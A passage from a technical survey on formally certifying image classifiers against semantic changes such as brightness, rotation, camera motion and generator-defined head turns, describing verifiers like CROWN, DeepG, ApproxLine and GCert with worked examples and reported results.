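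When ε exceeds 1, the inputs to the ReLUs can be negative, so no straight line matches the ReLU over the whole range. The verifier has to choose a line that stays below it, and both the constant zero and the ReLU's own input are valid choices. Choosing zero for both neurons drops the lower limit to −1 and the proof fails, while choosing the inputs keeps the limit at 1 and the proof works for any ε. α-CROWN, a later version, uses gradient ascent to improve such choices.

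CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final result, so it needs less computation than CROWN. It is popular for certified training, where the bounds must be recomputed at every training step. In the example, its bounds are as tight as CROWN's because the intervals for 1 + *z* and 1 − *z* are already exact.

All of these methods are sound, which means their lower limits on the margin may be too low but are never too high. A positive limit therefore always means a positive margin. The interval method is also incomplete, which means it can fail to prove a property that holds. It fails in this way at ε = 0.6, so that failure is not evidence against the network.

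Verifiers can recover some of the lost precision by splitting the problem. At ε = 0.8, interval bounds give a lower limit of −0.6 on the margin. If we split the range at zero and bound each half, the limit in each half is 0.2, and the two proofs together cover the whole range. *Branch and bound* repeats such splits until it proves every piece, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating its positive and negative inputs separately. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) works through a small network in which one ReLU receives inputs between −1 and 1, so its true output is between 0 and 1. The verifier encloses the outputs in a *zonotope*, a shape made from a centre and a list of directions, which extends below the true range to −0.5. Splitting the neuron at zero removes this error, because the ReLU is a straight line on either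 side.

The computation needed depends largely on how many pieces the inputs are split into. Koller and colleagues note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially. Their method reduces this number by tracing unsafe outputs back to the inputs that could cause them. In their example, where outputs of at least 1.5 are unsafe, one such step rules out seven eighths of the inputs before any splitting.

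### Why a pixel ball contains so little semantic variation

Suppose a picture shows vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between black and white. If the camera moves sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The two pictures look the same to a person, but on a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel has changed by 1, the largest change possible. A common radius for certificates on colour images is 8/255, or about 0.03, so this change is about 32 times the largest one such a certificate covers.

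Faces have fewer stripes but many edges. Suppose the frame of a woman's glasses has a pixel value of 0.1 and the skin beside it has a value of 0.7. If she turns her head slightly and the frame moves by one pixel, some pixels change by 0.6, about 19 times the radius. One such pixel is enough to put the new picture outside the ball.

A larger ball does not solve the problem. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a ball of radius 0.5 around any photograph contains the plain grey picture whose pixels are all 0.5. A classifier gives this picture only one answer, which must be wrong for either the ball around a face with glasses or the ball around a face without them, so no classifier can satisfy both specifications.

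Even when a change fits inside the ball, the ball describes it poorly, because it also contains pictures that the change cannot produce. Suppose a classifier looks for frames by checking that a skin pixel (0.6) is brighter than the neighbouring frame pixel (0.3), and the brightness of the whole picture varies by up to 0.2 either way. The difference between the pixels remains 0.3. But a pixel ball of radius 0.2 also contains pictures in which the skin is at 0.4 and the frame at 0.5, so the verifier cannot prove that the skin is always brighter. The ball treats the two pixels as independent, although one quantity changes both. The interval bounds in the earlier example had the same fault, but here it is in the precondition.

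### Putting the change in front of the network

A brightness change has only one parameter, so a verifier can take that parameter as its input instead of the pixels. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) does this with a tool called Semantify-NN. The tool represents the change as a function g that takes a parameter and returns the changed picture, and attaches g to the front of the classifier f as extra layers. The combined network f(g(·)) takes one or two numbers, such as the changes in brightness and contrast, and an ordinary pixel-ball verifier can check it over a range of those numbers.

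This works best if g consists of operations that the verifier can already handle. For brightness and contrast, each pixel *x* becomes

min(max((1 + *c*)*x* + *b*, 0), 1),

where *b* is the change in brightness, *c* is the change in contrast, and the minimum and maximum keep the result between 0 and 1. Mohapatra and colleagues rewrite this as a difference of two ReLUs, ReLU(*v*) − ReLU(*v* − 1), where *v* is the value before clipping. A pixel of 0.98 brightened by 0.05 gives 1.03 − 0.03 = 1, as it should.

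Hue also fits this approach, because a sum of ReLUs can represent any continuous piecewise linear function of one variable exactly. On the colour wheel, the red component of a fully saturated colour stays at its maximum for the first sixth of the circle, falls linearly to zero over the second, stays at zero for the next two, rises linearly back to its maximum over the fifth and stays there for the last.

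Mohapatra and colleagues tested five network architectures on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, and German traffic signs. They could certify ranges 100 to 1,000 times larger than when they converted the change into a pixel ball and used the same kind of verifier. Splitting the parameter range increased the certified ranges by a further 100 to 300%.

Whole-pixel shifts and square patches that cover part of the picture need no such method, because there are finitely many of them and a computer can try them all. This is impossible for rotations, because their angles vary continuously.

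### Enclosing every rotated picture

Rotation in this work means turning the flat picture. For a face, this corresponds to tilting the head towards a shoulder, so a certificate for "rotation by 30 degrees" does not certify the eyeglasses specification.

To find a pixel's colour after an image is rotated, a computer rotates the pixel's position back by the same angle and looks up the colour at that point in the original image. That point usually falls between pixels, so the computer takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. In an example from *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019), a 45-degree rotation sends the pixel at (5, 1) back to about (2.83, 4.24), where the averaged pixel value is 0.30.

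*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) explains why rotation is harder to verify than brightness. When brightness changes, every pixel value changes in proportion, so the pictures lie on a straight line in the space of all pictures, at least until some pixels reach black or white. Rotated pictures lie on a curve, which a verifier that works with flat-sided shapes has to enclose in such a shape. The shape also contains pictures that no rotation produces, and if the classifier misclassifies any of them, the proof fails.

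One can put rotation in front of the network, as Semantify-NN does, and bound each sine, cosine, product and absolute value in turn, but every step adds error, and the errors accumulate. DeepG, by Balunović and colleagues, instead treats the entire calculation for one pixel as a single function of the angle and looks for one straight line below it and one above.

It finds the lower line in three steps. In the example, the angle φ runs from 0 to 45 degrees, or 0 to 0.785 radians, and DeepG first samples the pixel at five angles:

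| Angle φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

A linear program then finds the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which is the closest fit underneath these five points. This line is not yet a valid lower bound, because at an angle of zero it gives 1.07, which is above the maximum pixel value.

The second step measures how far the line can rise above the true curve. DeepG divides the range of angles into pieces and calculates the gap at the centre of each. It then adds the most that the gap could grow between the centre and the edge, based on a limit on how steep the functions are. It keeps dividing the worst piece until the estimate is within a set tolerance. In the example, the estimate is 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.

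Finally, DeepG lowers the line by both amounts, to 0.97 − 0.90φ. This line is below the true pixel value at every angle, including unsampled ones. After doing the same for the upper line and for every other pixel, DeepG passes the lines to a verifier called DeepPoly, which works on the same principle as CROWN.

Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on 100 random images from each dataset, leaving out those the network misclassified before any change. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of the remaining images, and interval bounds certified 7.1%. For CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by up to 10 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% and interval bounds 28.4%. For MNIST digits shifted by up to 2 pixels in each direction, including fractions of a pixel, DeepG certified 77% and interval bounds certified none.

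Combined changes were harder to certify. When the digits could vary at once by 5% in size, 5 degrees in rotation, 5% in contrast and 0.01 in brightness, DeepG certified 34% of them. A search through 100 random combinations per image found no mistakes, so about two thirds of the digits had neither a proof nor a counterexample. An auditor who wants a certificate covering both head angle and lighting should expect the same difficulty.

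The certified share also depended strongly on how the network was trained. For shifts of up to 2 pixels, DeepG certified 12% of digits on an ordinary network. Adding shifted digits to the training data raised the share to 46.5%, and also training against small adversarial pixel changes raised it to 77%. All three networks had about 99% accuracy on unshifted digits, so a tester could not have predicted the difference from accuracy.

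### What has improved since 2019

DeepG was slow, and one reason for its failures was that it had to work with wide ranges of angles. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, replaced its repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Their tool, Super-DeepG, computes equally good bounds up to 526 times faster, which makes it practical to split the range of angles into many more pieces.

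A digit-classification network released by Balunović and colleagues correctly classified 98 of the first 100 test digits. DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 86 of these for rotations from −30 to 30 degrees when the range was split into 6-degree pieces, and all 98 when it was split into 1-degree pieces. The network was therefore right about the other 12 digits at every angle in the range, and the earlier proofs failed only because the bounds were loose. With the finer split, DeepG took 211 seconds per digit on an ordinary processor, and Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds.

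Using lines with corners can also tighten the bounds. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) takes this approach and calls geometric changes "intrinsically a much harder problem" than pixel balls. Cohen and colleagues report that it certified 91 digits with 6-degree pieces, five more than their own method, but took 28.3 seconds per digit.

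FGV, a verifier built for speed, uses plain intervals and splits the range of each change into extremely small pieces. It works well on networks trained to suit it. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, it split the 20-degree range into 100,000 pieces and certified 63.2% of images in about a second each. On a network without that training, it certified at most 23%, however small the pieces, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

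The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results with Super-DeepG. The percentages are of all test images, including those the network misclassified from the start. The 65% for CIFAR-10 is the same result as the 87.8% above, because 65 is 87.8% of the 74 images the network classified correctly. TinyImageNet is a harder set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and training | Rotation | Correct without rotation | Certified | Time per image |
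|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained by Balunović and colleagues | ±30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, trained for FGV | ±30° | 99.2% | 94.3% | 0.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Balunović and colleagues | ±10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10, trained for FGV | ±10° | 80.5% | 63.1% | 0.97 s |
| TinyImageNet, trained for FGV | ±5° | 26.0% | 13.0% | 1.28 s |

For digits, the problem is close to solved. The results in the last row are much less encouraging, because even the uncertified accuracy is only 26% and rotation by a few degrees halves what can be proved. On a TinyImageNet network with no geometric training, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for the same rotation. All of these images are far smaller than an ordinary portrait.

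Much of this progress comes from general-purpose verifiers, which compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. A typical problem consists of one network, one image with a pixel radius, and a time limit. α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound, came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

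A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to produce a counterexample that worked. A false proof therefore went unpenalized if no competitor found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* was built to expose this gap.

The competition's standard format describes inputs by ranges and has no built-in term for "rotated by up to 30 degrees". But a rotation can be added to the network as a first layer, as Cohen and colleagues do for auto_LiRPA, α,β-CROWN's underlying library. Improvements in general verifiers therefore also help with formula-defined changes.

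### Blur, and certificates from random samples

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If the tester defines the variation as a mixture of the sharp image and one fixed blurred version, every pixel changes linearly with the share of the blurred version, so bound propagation can handle this variation as it handles brightness. If the width of the blur varies instead, the weights change nonlinearly. Yuan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing work on blur offered only probabilistic certificates.

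Such certificates usually come from *randomized smoothing*, which replaces the classifier with a vote. For brightness, the system makes many copies of the photograph, adds a random amount of brightness to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the random amounts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier answers "glasses" with probability *p*, the vote remains "glasses" for every change in brightness smaller than

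σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the classifier is right at every brightness up to some level and wrong at every brightness beyond it. Brightening the photograph moves the centre of the bell curve towards that level, and the correct answer loses votes as fast as possible. Even then, the winning answer changes only once the centre reaches that level.

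The value of *p* has to be estimated from samples. If the classifier outputs "glasses" for all of 1,000 random copies, then *p* is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.1, the certificate then covers brightness changes of up to about 0.25. This guarantee is stronger than the one from the 299 random tests described earlier, because it applies to every brightness in the range, while those tests limited only the average failure rate. There remains a 0.1% risk that the sample was misleading.

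The method treats the network as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's size or architecture. However, the certificate applies to the vote, not the original classifier, and each new photograph takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network. Cohen and colleagues reject smoothing for aircraft because they want deterministic guarantees.

The argument also assumes that two changes in a row are equivalent to one change of the same kind. This holds for brightness unless pixels clip. Once a photograph is overexposed, darkening it does not bring back the lost detail. Rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 is not quite the same as rotating it by 30, because each rotation averages neighbouring pixels again, so a certificate for rotation must allow for this error. TSS (2021) and GSmooth (2022) extend smoothing from pixel noise to changes of this kind.

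Smoothing also gave the first certificates for a moving camera, according to *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025). Hu and colleagues introduced the method, called camera-motion smoothing, in 2022. It covers small changes in the camera's position and direction, and needs a dense *point cloud*, a set of measured points on the surfaces in the scene. A 2024 version is more efficient but, in Ji and colleagues' assessment, still covers only modest movements.

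### Certified rendering

If a computer has a three-dimensional model of a scene, the program that draws the scene is a formula whose input is the camera's position. A verifier can run a range of camera positions through this program to get limits for the colour of each pixel. In an earlier paper, also called *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) show these limits as two pictures, one dark and one light, for a toy bulldozer and a camera that moves sideways by 10 centimetres. Every picture the camera can take along the way has pixel values between those of the two pictures.

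Ji and colleagues do this for two kinds of scene model, both learnable from photographs. A *Gaussian splat* scene consists of up to a million soft, coloured blobs. A *neural radiance field* (NeRF) is a network that returns the colour and density at any point in space. In both, a pixel's colour is a sum over everything along the line of sight, with nearer things hiding those behind them.

Blobs that hide one another are the difficult part for bound propagation, because the opacity of each blob affects the contribution of every blob behind it. Bounding each contribution separately repeats the error from the two-neuron example. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with five points along a ray, whose opacities can each vary by 0.1. Separate bounds put the pixel's brightness between 0.780 and 1.029, although none of the points is brighter than 1. When they rearranged the formula so that each opacity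 occurs only once, the range narrowed to between 0.826 and 0.926. In 10,000 random trials, the brightness ranged from 0.831 to 0.922.

They then moved a virtual camera in a full circle around an aeroplane, a car and a truck, and checked whether a CIFAR-10 classifier named each object correctly. For the splat scenes, they divided the circle into 62,832 pieces of about 0.006 degrees. The table compares the share of pieces in which the classifier was right about sampled pictures with the share in which they could prove it was always right.

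| Object and scene model | Correct on samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, splats | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Car, splats | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
| Truck, splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |
| Aeroplane, NeRF | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 hours |
| Car, NeRF | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2 hours |

The pieces have to be this small because the limits on the pixels widen quickly. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues turned the camera by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, in front of the toy bulldozer. For at least one pixel, the limits ran from black to white, so they gave no information about that pixel. In sampled pictures, the most variable pixel changed almost as much, so most of this width comes from real changes in the picture. An edge that moves across a pixel changes it completely, as in the striped picture.

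This is the closest such proofs come to the eyeglasses specification. Moving a camera around a still head gives the same views as turning the head, except that the light and background stay fixed relative to the head. With a three-dimensional model of one woman wearing her glasses, an auditor could in principle certify the classifier from −30 to 30 degrees. At the resolution used for the aeroplane, that would take about 10,500 pieces. The certificate would apply only to the model of her head, in that lighting. It would hold for the woman herself only if the model matches reality, an assumption Ji and colleagues list as a limitation. Thin metal frames and reflective lenses would make that assumption hard to meet.

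Related work certifies measurements instead of class labels. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) constructs a network that estimates the camera's position and direction from an image of a known object, with a proven limit on its error as long as the whole object is visible. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) encloses all the images that an uncertain camera position could produce and computes certified estimates for a landing aircraft. With a head-angle extractor that had a proven error limit, an auditor could set the safety margin exactly, which is not possible with existing estimators, whose average error is 8 degrees. However, both methods require knowing the target's shape in advance, and the shape of a face varies from person to person.

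### Why a turning head has no formula

Every proof in this section starts from a function that takes a picture or scene and a few parameters, and returns the changed picture. A photograph contains nearly everything this function needs to change brightness, contrast or blur, or to rotate the picture in its own plane, but it lacks much of what the function needs to show a head turning.

Suppose two women look identical in frontal photographs, but one has a nose that is a centimetre longer. After both turn 30 degrees, the tips of their noses are half a centimetre apart in the picture, because a point moves sideways by its depth multiplied by the sine of the angle. That is 5 pixels if a centimetre of face covers 10. Any formula that uses only the frontal photograph and the angle gives the same result for both women, so it can't be right for both. The frontal photograph also doesn't show the side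 of the head or most of the arms of the glasses, which come into view as the head turns.

Yuan and colleagues also class changes of posture and facial expression as changes without an explicit mathematical formula. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a three-dimensional scan of the particular person or a generator trained on many faces, which can supply a plausible guess for anybody. Yuan and colleagues use a generator and run their proofs through its latent space.

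## Proofs about every image a generator can draw along a direction

Semantify-NN puts a formula for brightness in front of a classifier and verifies the two as one network. A trained generator can take the place of the formula. If G turns a latent code *z* into a picture and f scores the picture, then f(G(*z*)) is a single network that takes a code and returns a score. Suppose *z* is the code of a woman's frontal portrait and *n* is the pose direction. For the eyeglasses specification, the verifier has to prove that

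f(G(*z* + α*n*)) ≤ 0 for every α from −*a* to *a*,

where *a* is the value of α that turns her head by 30 degrees, and a score of zero or below means glasses. The inputs now form a straight line in the latent space.

### Following a line through the layers

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, describe their method, ApproxLine, as the first to verify visible changes of this kind. A 2021 version has the name GenProve. ApproxLine needs no pose direction. It starts from a photograph of a head turned to one side and the mirror image of that photograph, in which the head faces the other way. An encoder converts the two pictures into codes *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the line between them consists of the codes

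*e*₁ + α(*e*₂ − *e*₁), with α between 0 and 1.

As α rises, the generator draws the head turning from one side to the other. If the woman looks 30 degrees to the left in the photograph, the line should cover the whole range of the eyeglasses specification. Mirroring also flips the parting in her hair and the direction of the light, so those change along the line too.

A layer that computes weighted sums keeps a straight line straight. A ReLU bends the line wherever one of its inputs crosses zero. The verifier can find the bends, cut the line there, and track only the end points of each piece. This method is exact, and Sotoudeh and Thakur had already used it on classifiers in 2019 as ExactLine. Generators bend the line far more often than classifiers do, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. ApproxLine saves memory by replacing some of the pieces with boxes,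 which give a range for each number, as in interval bound propagation.

Mirman and colleagues explain this with a toy picture made of only two numbers. By the time the line leaves the generator, it has become a chain of four pieces that runs from (1, 2) through (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5) and (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2). Each piece has a weight, which is the share of the original line that it came from. The weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier then applies a ReLU. Two of the pieces cross zero halfway along, so the verifier cuts each of them in two and divides its weight equally:

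| Piece after the ReLU | From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0, 2.5) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0, 2.5) | (0, 3) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 3.5) | (0, 4) | 0.1 |
| 5 | (0, 4) | (1, 4.5) | 0.1 |
| 6 | (1, 4.5) | (3.5, 2) | 0.4 |

Pieces 1 to 5 are short and close together, so ApproxLine puts them all in one box with a weight of 0.6, where the first number is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 2 and 4.5. This replaces seven points with four: two corners of the box and the two ends of piece 6. But the box also contains points, such as (0.5, 3), that no code on the line produces.

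The last layer computes a score for each of two classes. Everywhere in the box, class 1 has the higher score, so the box's weight counts towards the guarantee. Piece 6 contains a point where class 1 scores 2.75 and class 2 scores 3, so its weight does not count. The classifier therefore chooses class 1 for at least 0.6 of the codes on the line. The true share is higher, because piece 6 begins at a corner of the box, where class 1 still has the higher score. The codes are spread evenly along a straight piece, so the verifier can cut piece 6 where the two scores are equal and count the exact weight of the part where class 1 scores higher. It cannot do this for a box, because the codes could lie anywhere inside.

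When every piece and every box gives the right class, the lower bound is 1 and the specification holds along the whole line. Otherwise, ApproxLine gives lower and upper bounds on the share of codes that the classifier gets right, and these bounds are certain, unlike a statistical certificate. However, this is a share of codes, not of angles. If the generated head turns slowly near the front and quickly near the sides, 0.6 of the codes could cover much less than 0.6 of the angles.

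### Why convex enclosures fail on a turning head

Most of the verifiers in the previous section enclose the possible values at each layer in a convex shape. A convex shape that contains two pictures also contains every blend of them, including their pixel-by-pixel average. For a head turned left and the same head turned right, the average is a double exposure with two noses and two faint pairs of glasses. A classifier that detects glasses at every real angle may find none in the double exposure, so the proof fails. Tighter convex shapes cannot prevent this, because even the smallest one that contains both pictures contains their average.

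Mirman and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of MNIST digit images. Two precise convex methods, Zonotope and DeepZono, failed to prove anything. The exact method succeeded on these small images but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

Splitting the line of codes into many short pieces and verifying each separately should reduce the problem, because the images at the two ends of a short piece are nearly the same. Super-DeepG makes convex bounds work for rotation in this way. The number of pieces needed for a generated head depends on how quickly edges move across pixels, and the experiments with certified rendering suggest it would be large.

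### What ApproxLine proved about faces

For faces, Mirman and colleagues used CelebA photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The generator had 74,128 neurons and took codes of 32 or 64 numbers. The classifier, which detected CelebA's 40 labelled attributes, had 24,676 neurons, so three quarters of the joined network's neurons served only to draw the picture. AuditAI avoids this extra computation by verifying the classifier on latent codes without drawing images.

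The first experiment used 100 pairs of celebrity images with matching attributes and measured the share of the line between each pair on which the classifier found those attributes. ApproxLine's lower and upper bounds on the average share differed by less than 0.002 and took under 30 seconds to compute. The exact method often ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card. Random sampling often failed to reach the same precision within a minute, even though its bounds had to hold with only 99.99% confidence.

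The turning-head experiment used one photograph and its mirror image, with four generators. In the worst case, 32 of the 40 attributes provably kept their correct value along the entire line, and the rest changed somewhere on it. Each calculation took less than 50 seconds. The result covers only one head, so it demonstrates the method but gives almost no information about how the classifier treats turned heads in general.

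Another experiment added a moustache to one face by moving its code along a "moustache" direction. The classifier's answers for thirty attributes, including "bald" and "young", provably stayed the same. Its answer for "no beard" changed for some codes and was correct for between 83.522% and 83.528% of them. These bounds are very tight, but the result is hard to interpret. The classifier may have mistaken the moustache for a beard, or the generator may have drawn some beard along with the moustache, in which case the classifier was right to change its answer.

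Mirman and colleagues allow for this ambiguity. They say one can use a trusted classifier to check a generator, use a trusted generator to check a classifier, or trust neither and check only whether the two are consistent. An auditor of the eyeglasses classifier needs a trusted generator, and the proof itself is not evidence that the generator can be trusted.

### Directions instead of end pictures

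Yuan and colleagues criticise the use of two end pictures. A tester who wants to change a dog's pose from lying to standing may have no photograph of the same dog standing. Between two faces at different angles, the gender may change as well as the angle. A picture rotated by 90 degrees can even appear between the original and a copy rotated by 30. Their tool, GCert, instead starts from one picture and moves its code along a direction. For this to work, they require *independence*, meaning that moving along the direction changes only one property, and *continuity*, meaning that the property changes without jumps.

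Yuan and colleagues look for independent directions in the generator's *Jacobian* J(*z*), a table of how fast each pixel changes as each number in the code *z* changes. A small step Δ*z* changes the picture by about J(*z*)Δ*z*. GCert computes the matrix JᵀJ, separates a simpler matrix from the noise, and decomposes it into perpendicular directions. Only some of these directions noticeably change the picture. For face images 256 pixels square, they found about 35 directions that changed the whole picture, compared with between two and four for the tiny CIFAR-10 images.

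The same calculation can confine a change to part of the picture. To close a woman's eyes, GCert computes one Jacobian for the pixels around her eyes and another for the rest of the picture. It then takes a direction that changes the eyes and keeps only the component that leaves the rest unchanged.

Perpendicular directions do not guarantee independent properties. StyleGAN's age and eyeglasses directions, for example, were almost perpendicular but did not control the two properties independently. GCert's directions meet a stronger condition: for small steps, the pixel changes they cause are also roughly at right angles. But turning a head and removing its glasses change many of the same pixels, so a GCert direction is not guaranteed to change only the head angle. A person has to check the pictures, because Yuan and colleagues write that it is infeasible to decide automatically whether a particular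 perceptual change is present or how far it has gone. They therefore measured independence using shifts, rotations and changes of size, which they could check by drawing a rectangle around each object, and they show examples for faces.

### Retraining a generator to change smoothly

An ordinary generator can jump, so that two nearby codes give very different pictures. Yuan and colleagues define continuity by requiring a constant *C* such that, for any two codes,

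(distance between codes) / *C* ≤ difference between pictures ≤ *C* × (distance between codes).

The upper limit rules out jumps, and the lower limit rules out two different codes that give the same picture. Taken literally, the lower limit means that no direction can leave the picture unchanged, but GCert relies on such directions to close eyes. The lower limit can therefore apply only to codes that differ along directions that change the picture.

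To obtain continuity, they continue training the generator with an extra penalty. At each step they pick two random codes, *z*₀ and *z*₁, and a point a fraction λ of the way from the first to the second. The penalty is the size of

G(*z*₀ + λ(*z*₁ − *z*₀)) − [λG(*z*₁) + (1 − λ)G(*z*₀)].

(The published formula subtracts one end picture from the other where this report adds them, but the explanation beside it fits only a sum.) The penalty is zero when the picture drawn part of the way along is a blend of the two end pictures. On its own, it would train the generator to draw the double exposures that defeat convex verifiers. The original training objective, which rewards realistic pictures, still applies and counteracts this. Training has to balance the two, and Yuan and colleagues expect the picture quality not to suffer.

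They checked the result by generating images between pairs of images that differed by a known rotation, shift, shear or change in size. In 10,000 checks, no intermediate image differed from either endpoint by more than the endpoints differed from each other. They also estimated *C* from 10,000 inputs per dataset and found values between 2 and 5. These are samples, so the generated image could still change abruptly between the sampled codes.

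If a direction is independent and continuous, the codes on one line generate all the changed pictures and no others. The exact line-cutting method can then give a complete answer, meaning that every failed proof comes with a generated picture that the classifier gets wrong. According to Yuan and colleagues, the complexity of complete verification falls from about (2ᴺ)ᴸ to (N²)ᴸ for a classifier with L layers of up to N neurons. The lower complexity is polynomial in N if L is fixed.

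The exact method needs a generator made entirely of straight-line functions such as ReLUs. Many generators end with a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues replace it with two ReLUs that cut off values outside that range. A verifier can also handle the curve directly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey's doctoral thesis (2024), presents a framework for S-shaped functions in a chapter on certification against real-world distribution shifts and applies it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. The framework is a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which starts with a rough straight-line approximation and refines it when the roughness produces a false counterexample.

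### Results for digits, faces and weather

Yuan and colleagues compared GCert's limits on each pixel with those of DeepG, the rotation verifier from the previous section. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, the average gap between a pixel's lower and upper limits was 0.075 with GCert and 0.120 with DeepG. For shifts of up to 4 pixels, the gaps were 0.087 and 0.144. GCert's gaps are therefore about 40% narrower than DeepG's. The "around 60% tighter" in the paper's introduction corresponds to how much wider DeepG's gaps are than GCert's.

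DeepG's limits contain every picture that the rotation formula produces, while GCert's contain every picture that the generator draws as its code moves along the rotation direction. If a correctly rotated digit falls outside GCert's limits, the narrower gap between those limits is a defect. Yuan and colleagues did not compare the two sets pixel by pixel, because different ways of averaging neighbouring pixels give different values for the same rotation. Their rectangle checks are evidence that the angles are right, but they don't test individual pixels.

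They used the exact method to measure how far each of 100 digits could rotate before the classifier changed its answer. The average was 41.1 degrees for a three-layer fully connected network and 72.3 degrees for a six-layer network with convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the picture. Training the six-layer network on shifted and rotated digits raised its average to 90.0 degrees. Each proof took less than four seconds.

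For faces, they tested a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They changed one photograph in each of 100 pairs from CelebA, all 64 pixels square, and used GenProve to bound the share of changed pictures on which the network's answer stayed the same.

| Change | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Direction the face points | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
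| Nose size | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Eyes opened or closed, or glasses added | 60.3% | 69.7% |

Turning the head hardly affected this network, while changes around the eyes often did, which seems plausible because face recognition relies heavily on the eyes. But the size of the head turns isn't given in degrees, so the 97.6% could apply to a range of 10 degrees or 40. An eyeglasses classifier also has a different task, and could depend on details of the glasses frame that move or disappear when the head turns.

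The weather experiments used 500 pictures from a car's camera, each 256 by 128 pixels, and a network that predicts the steering angle. Yuan and colleagues trained one generator for rain and one for fog. The training photographs of different weather did not have to show the same places. They used AI², a convex verifier, to try to prove that the network's steering decision stayed the same. In rain, the proof succeeded for 97.5%, 80.3% and 70.9% of pictures at weather strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In fog, it succeeded for 96.2%, 75.2% and 61.7% at the same strengths. Because AI² is incomplete, the failures include both real mistakes by the network and cases where the verifier's bounds were too loose.

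A convex method did well here, although convex methods proved nothing about the lines between digits. It probably did well because nothing in the scene moves sideways, as a nose or a glasses frame does, so the average of a clear picture and a foggy one is a slightly foggy picture. The blends that a convex shape adds are therefore close to pictures that the specification should cover anyway.

All of these pictures are small by current standards. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues could generate faces at 256 by 256 pixels but wrote that pictures of this size were too large for existing verifiers. Diffusion models, which produce many of today's most realistic pictures, would be even harder to verify because they usually run a large network many times in succession to draw one picture. If each run counts as more layers, the exponent L in the amount of computation GCert needs grows with every run, and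 that amount becomes impractical even though it is polynomial in N.

### From a line to a region

The exact method is computationally practical because the codes lie on a line, which breaks into line segments. A proof covering head angle and lighting together needs at least a two-dimensional patch of codes, which breaks into polygons instead. Separate proofs along the two directions would miss failures that occur only when both change.

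General verifiers can handle such regions, at least for small systems. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies devices that send a picture by radio as a short latent code. The researchers join the encoder, the decoder that redraws the picture, and a classifier into one network, then run NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN on it, the two best tools of the 2025 verification competition. The variation is interference, which can shift every number in the code at once. The tools proved 263 of 600 specifications.

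These figures do not carry over directly to faces, because interference is not a semantic variation. But the joined network has the same form, and code length made a large difference. Le and colleagues proved half of the specifications with codes of 16 numbers, but with 64 numbers the tools found a counterexample or gave no answer for nearly all of them. Even the older face generators in the studies above used codes of 32 to 512 numbers. An auditor would therefore do better to vary only a few meaningful directions and keep the rest of the code fixed, although the proof would then cover less.

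### Learning the changes from pairs of photographs

In ApproxLine and GCert, the generator draws the entire face from its code, including everything that should stay the same. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, give the generator the original picture as well as a code. The code then has to describe only the change. They train this generator on pairs of pictures in which one is an altered version of the other, and define the set of allowed changes to a picture *x* as

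S(*x*) = { g(*u*, *x*) : ‖*u*‖ ≤ ε },

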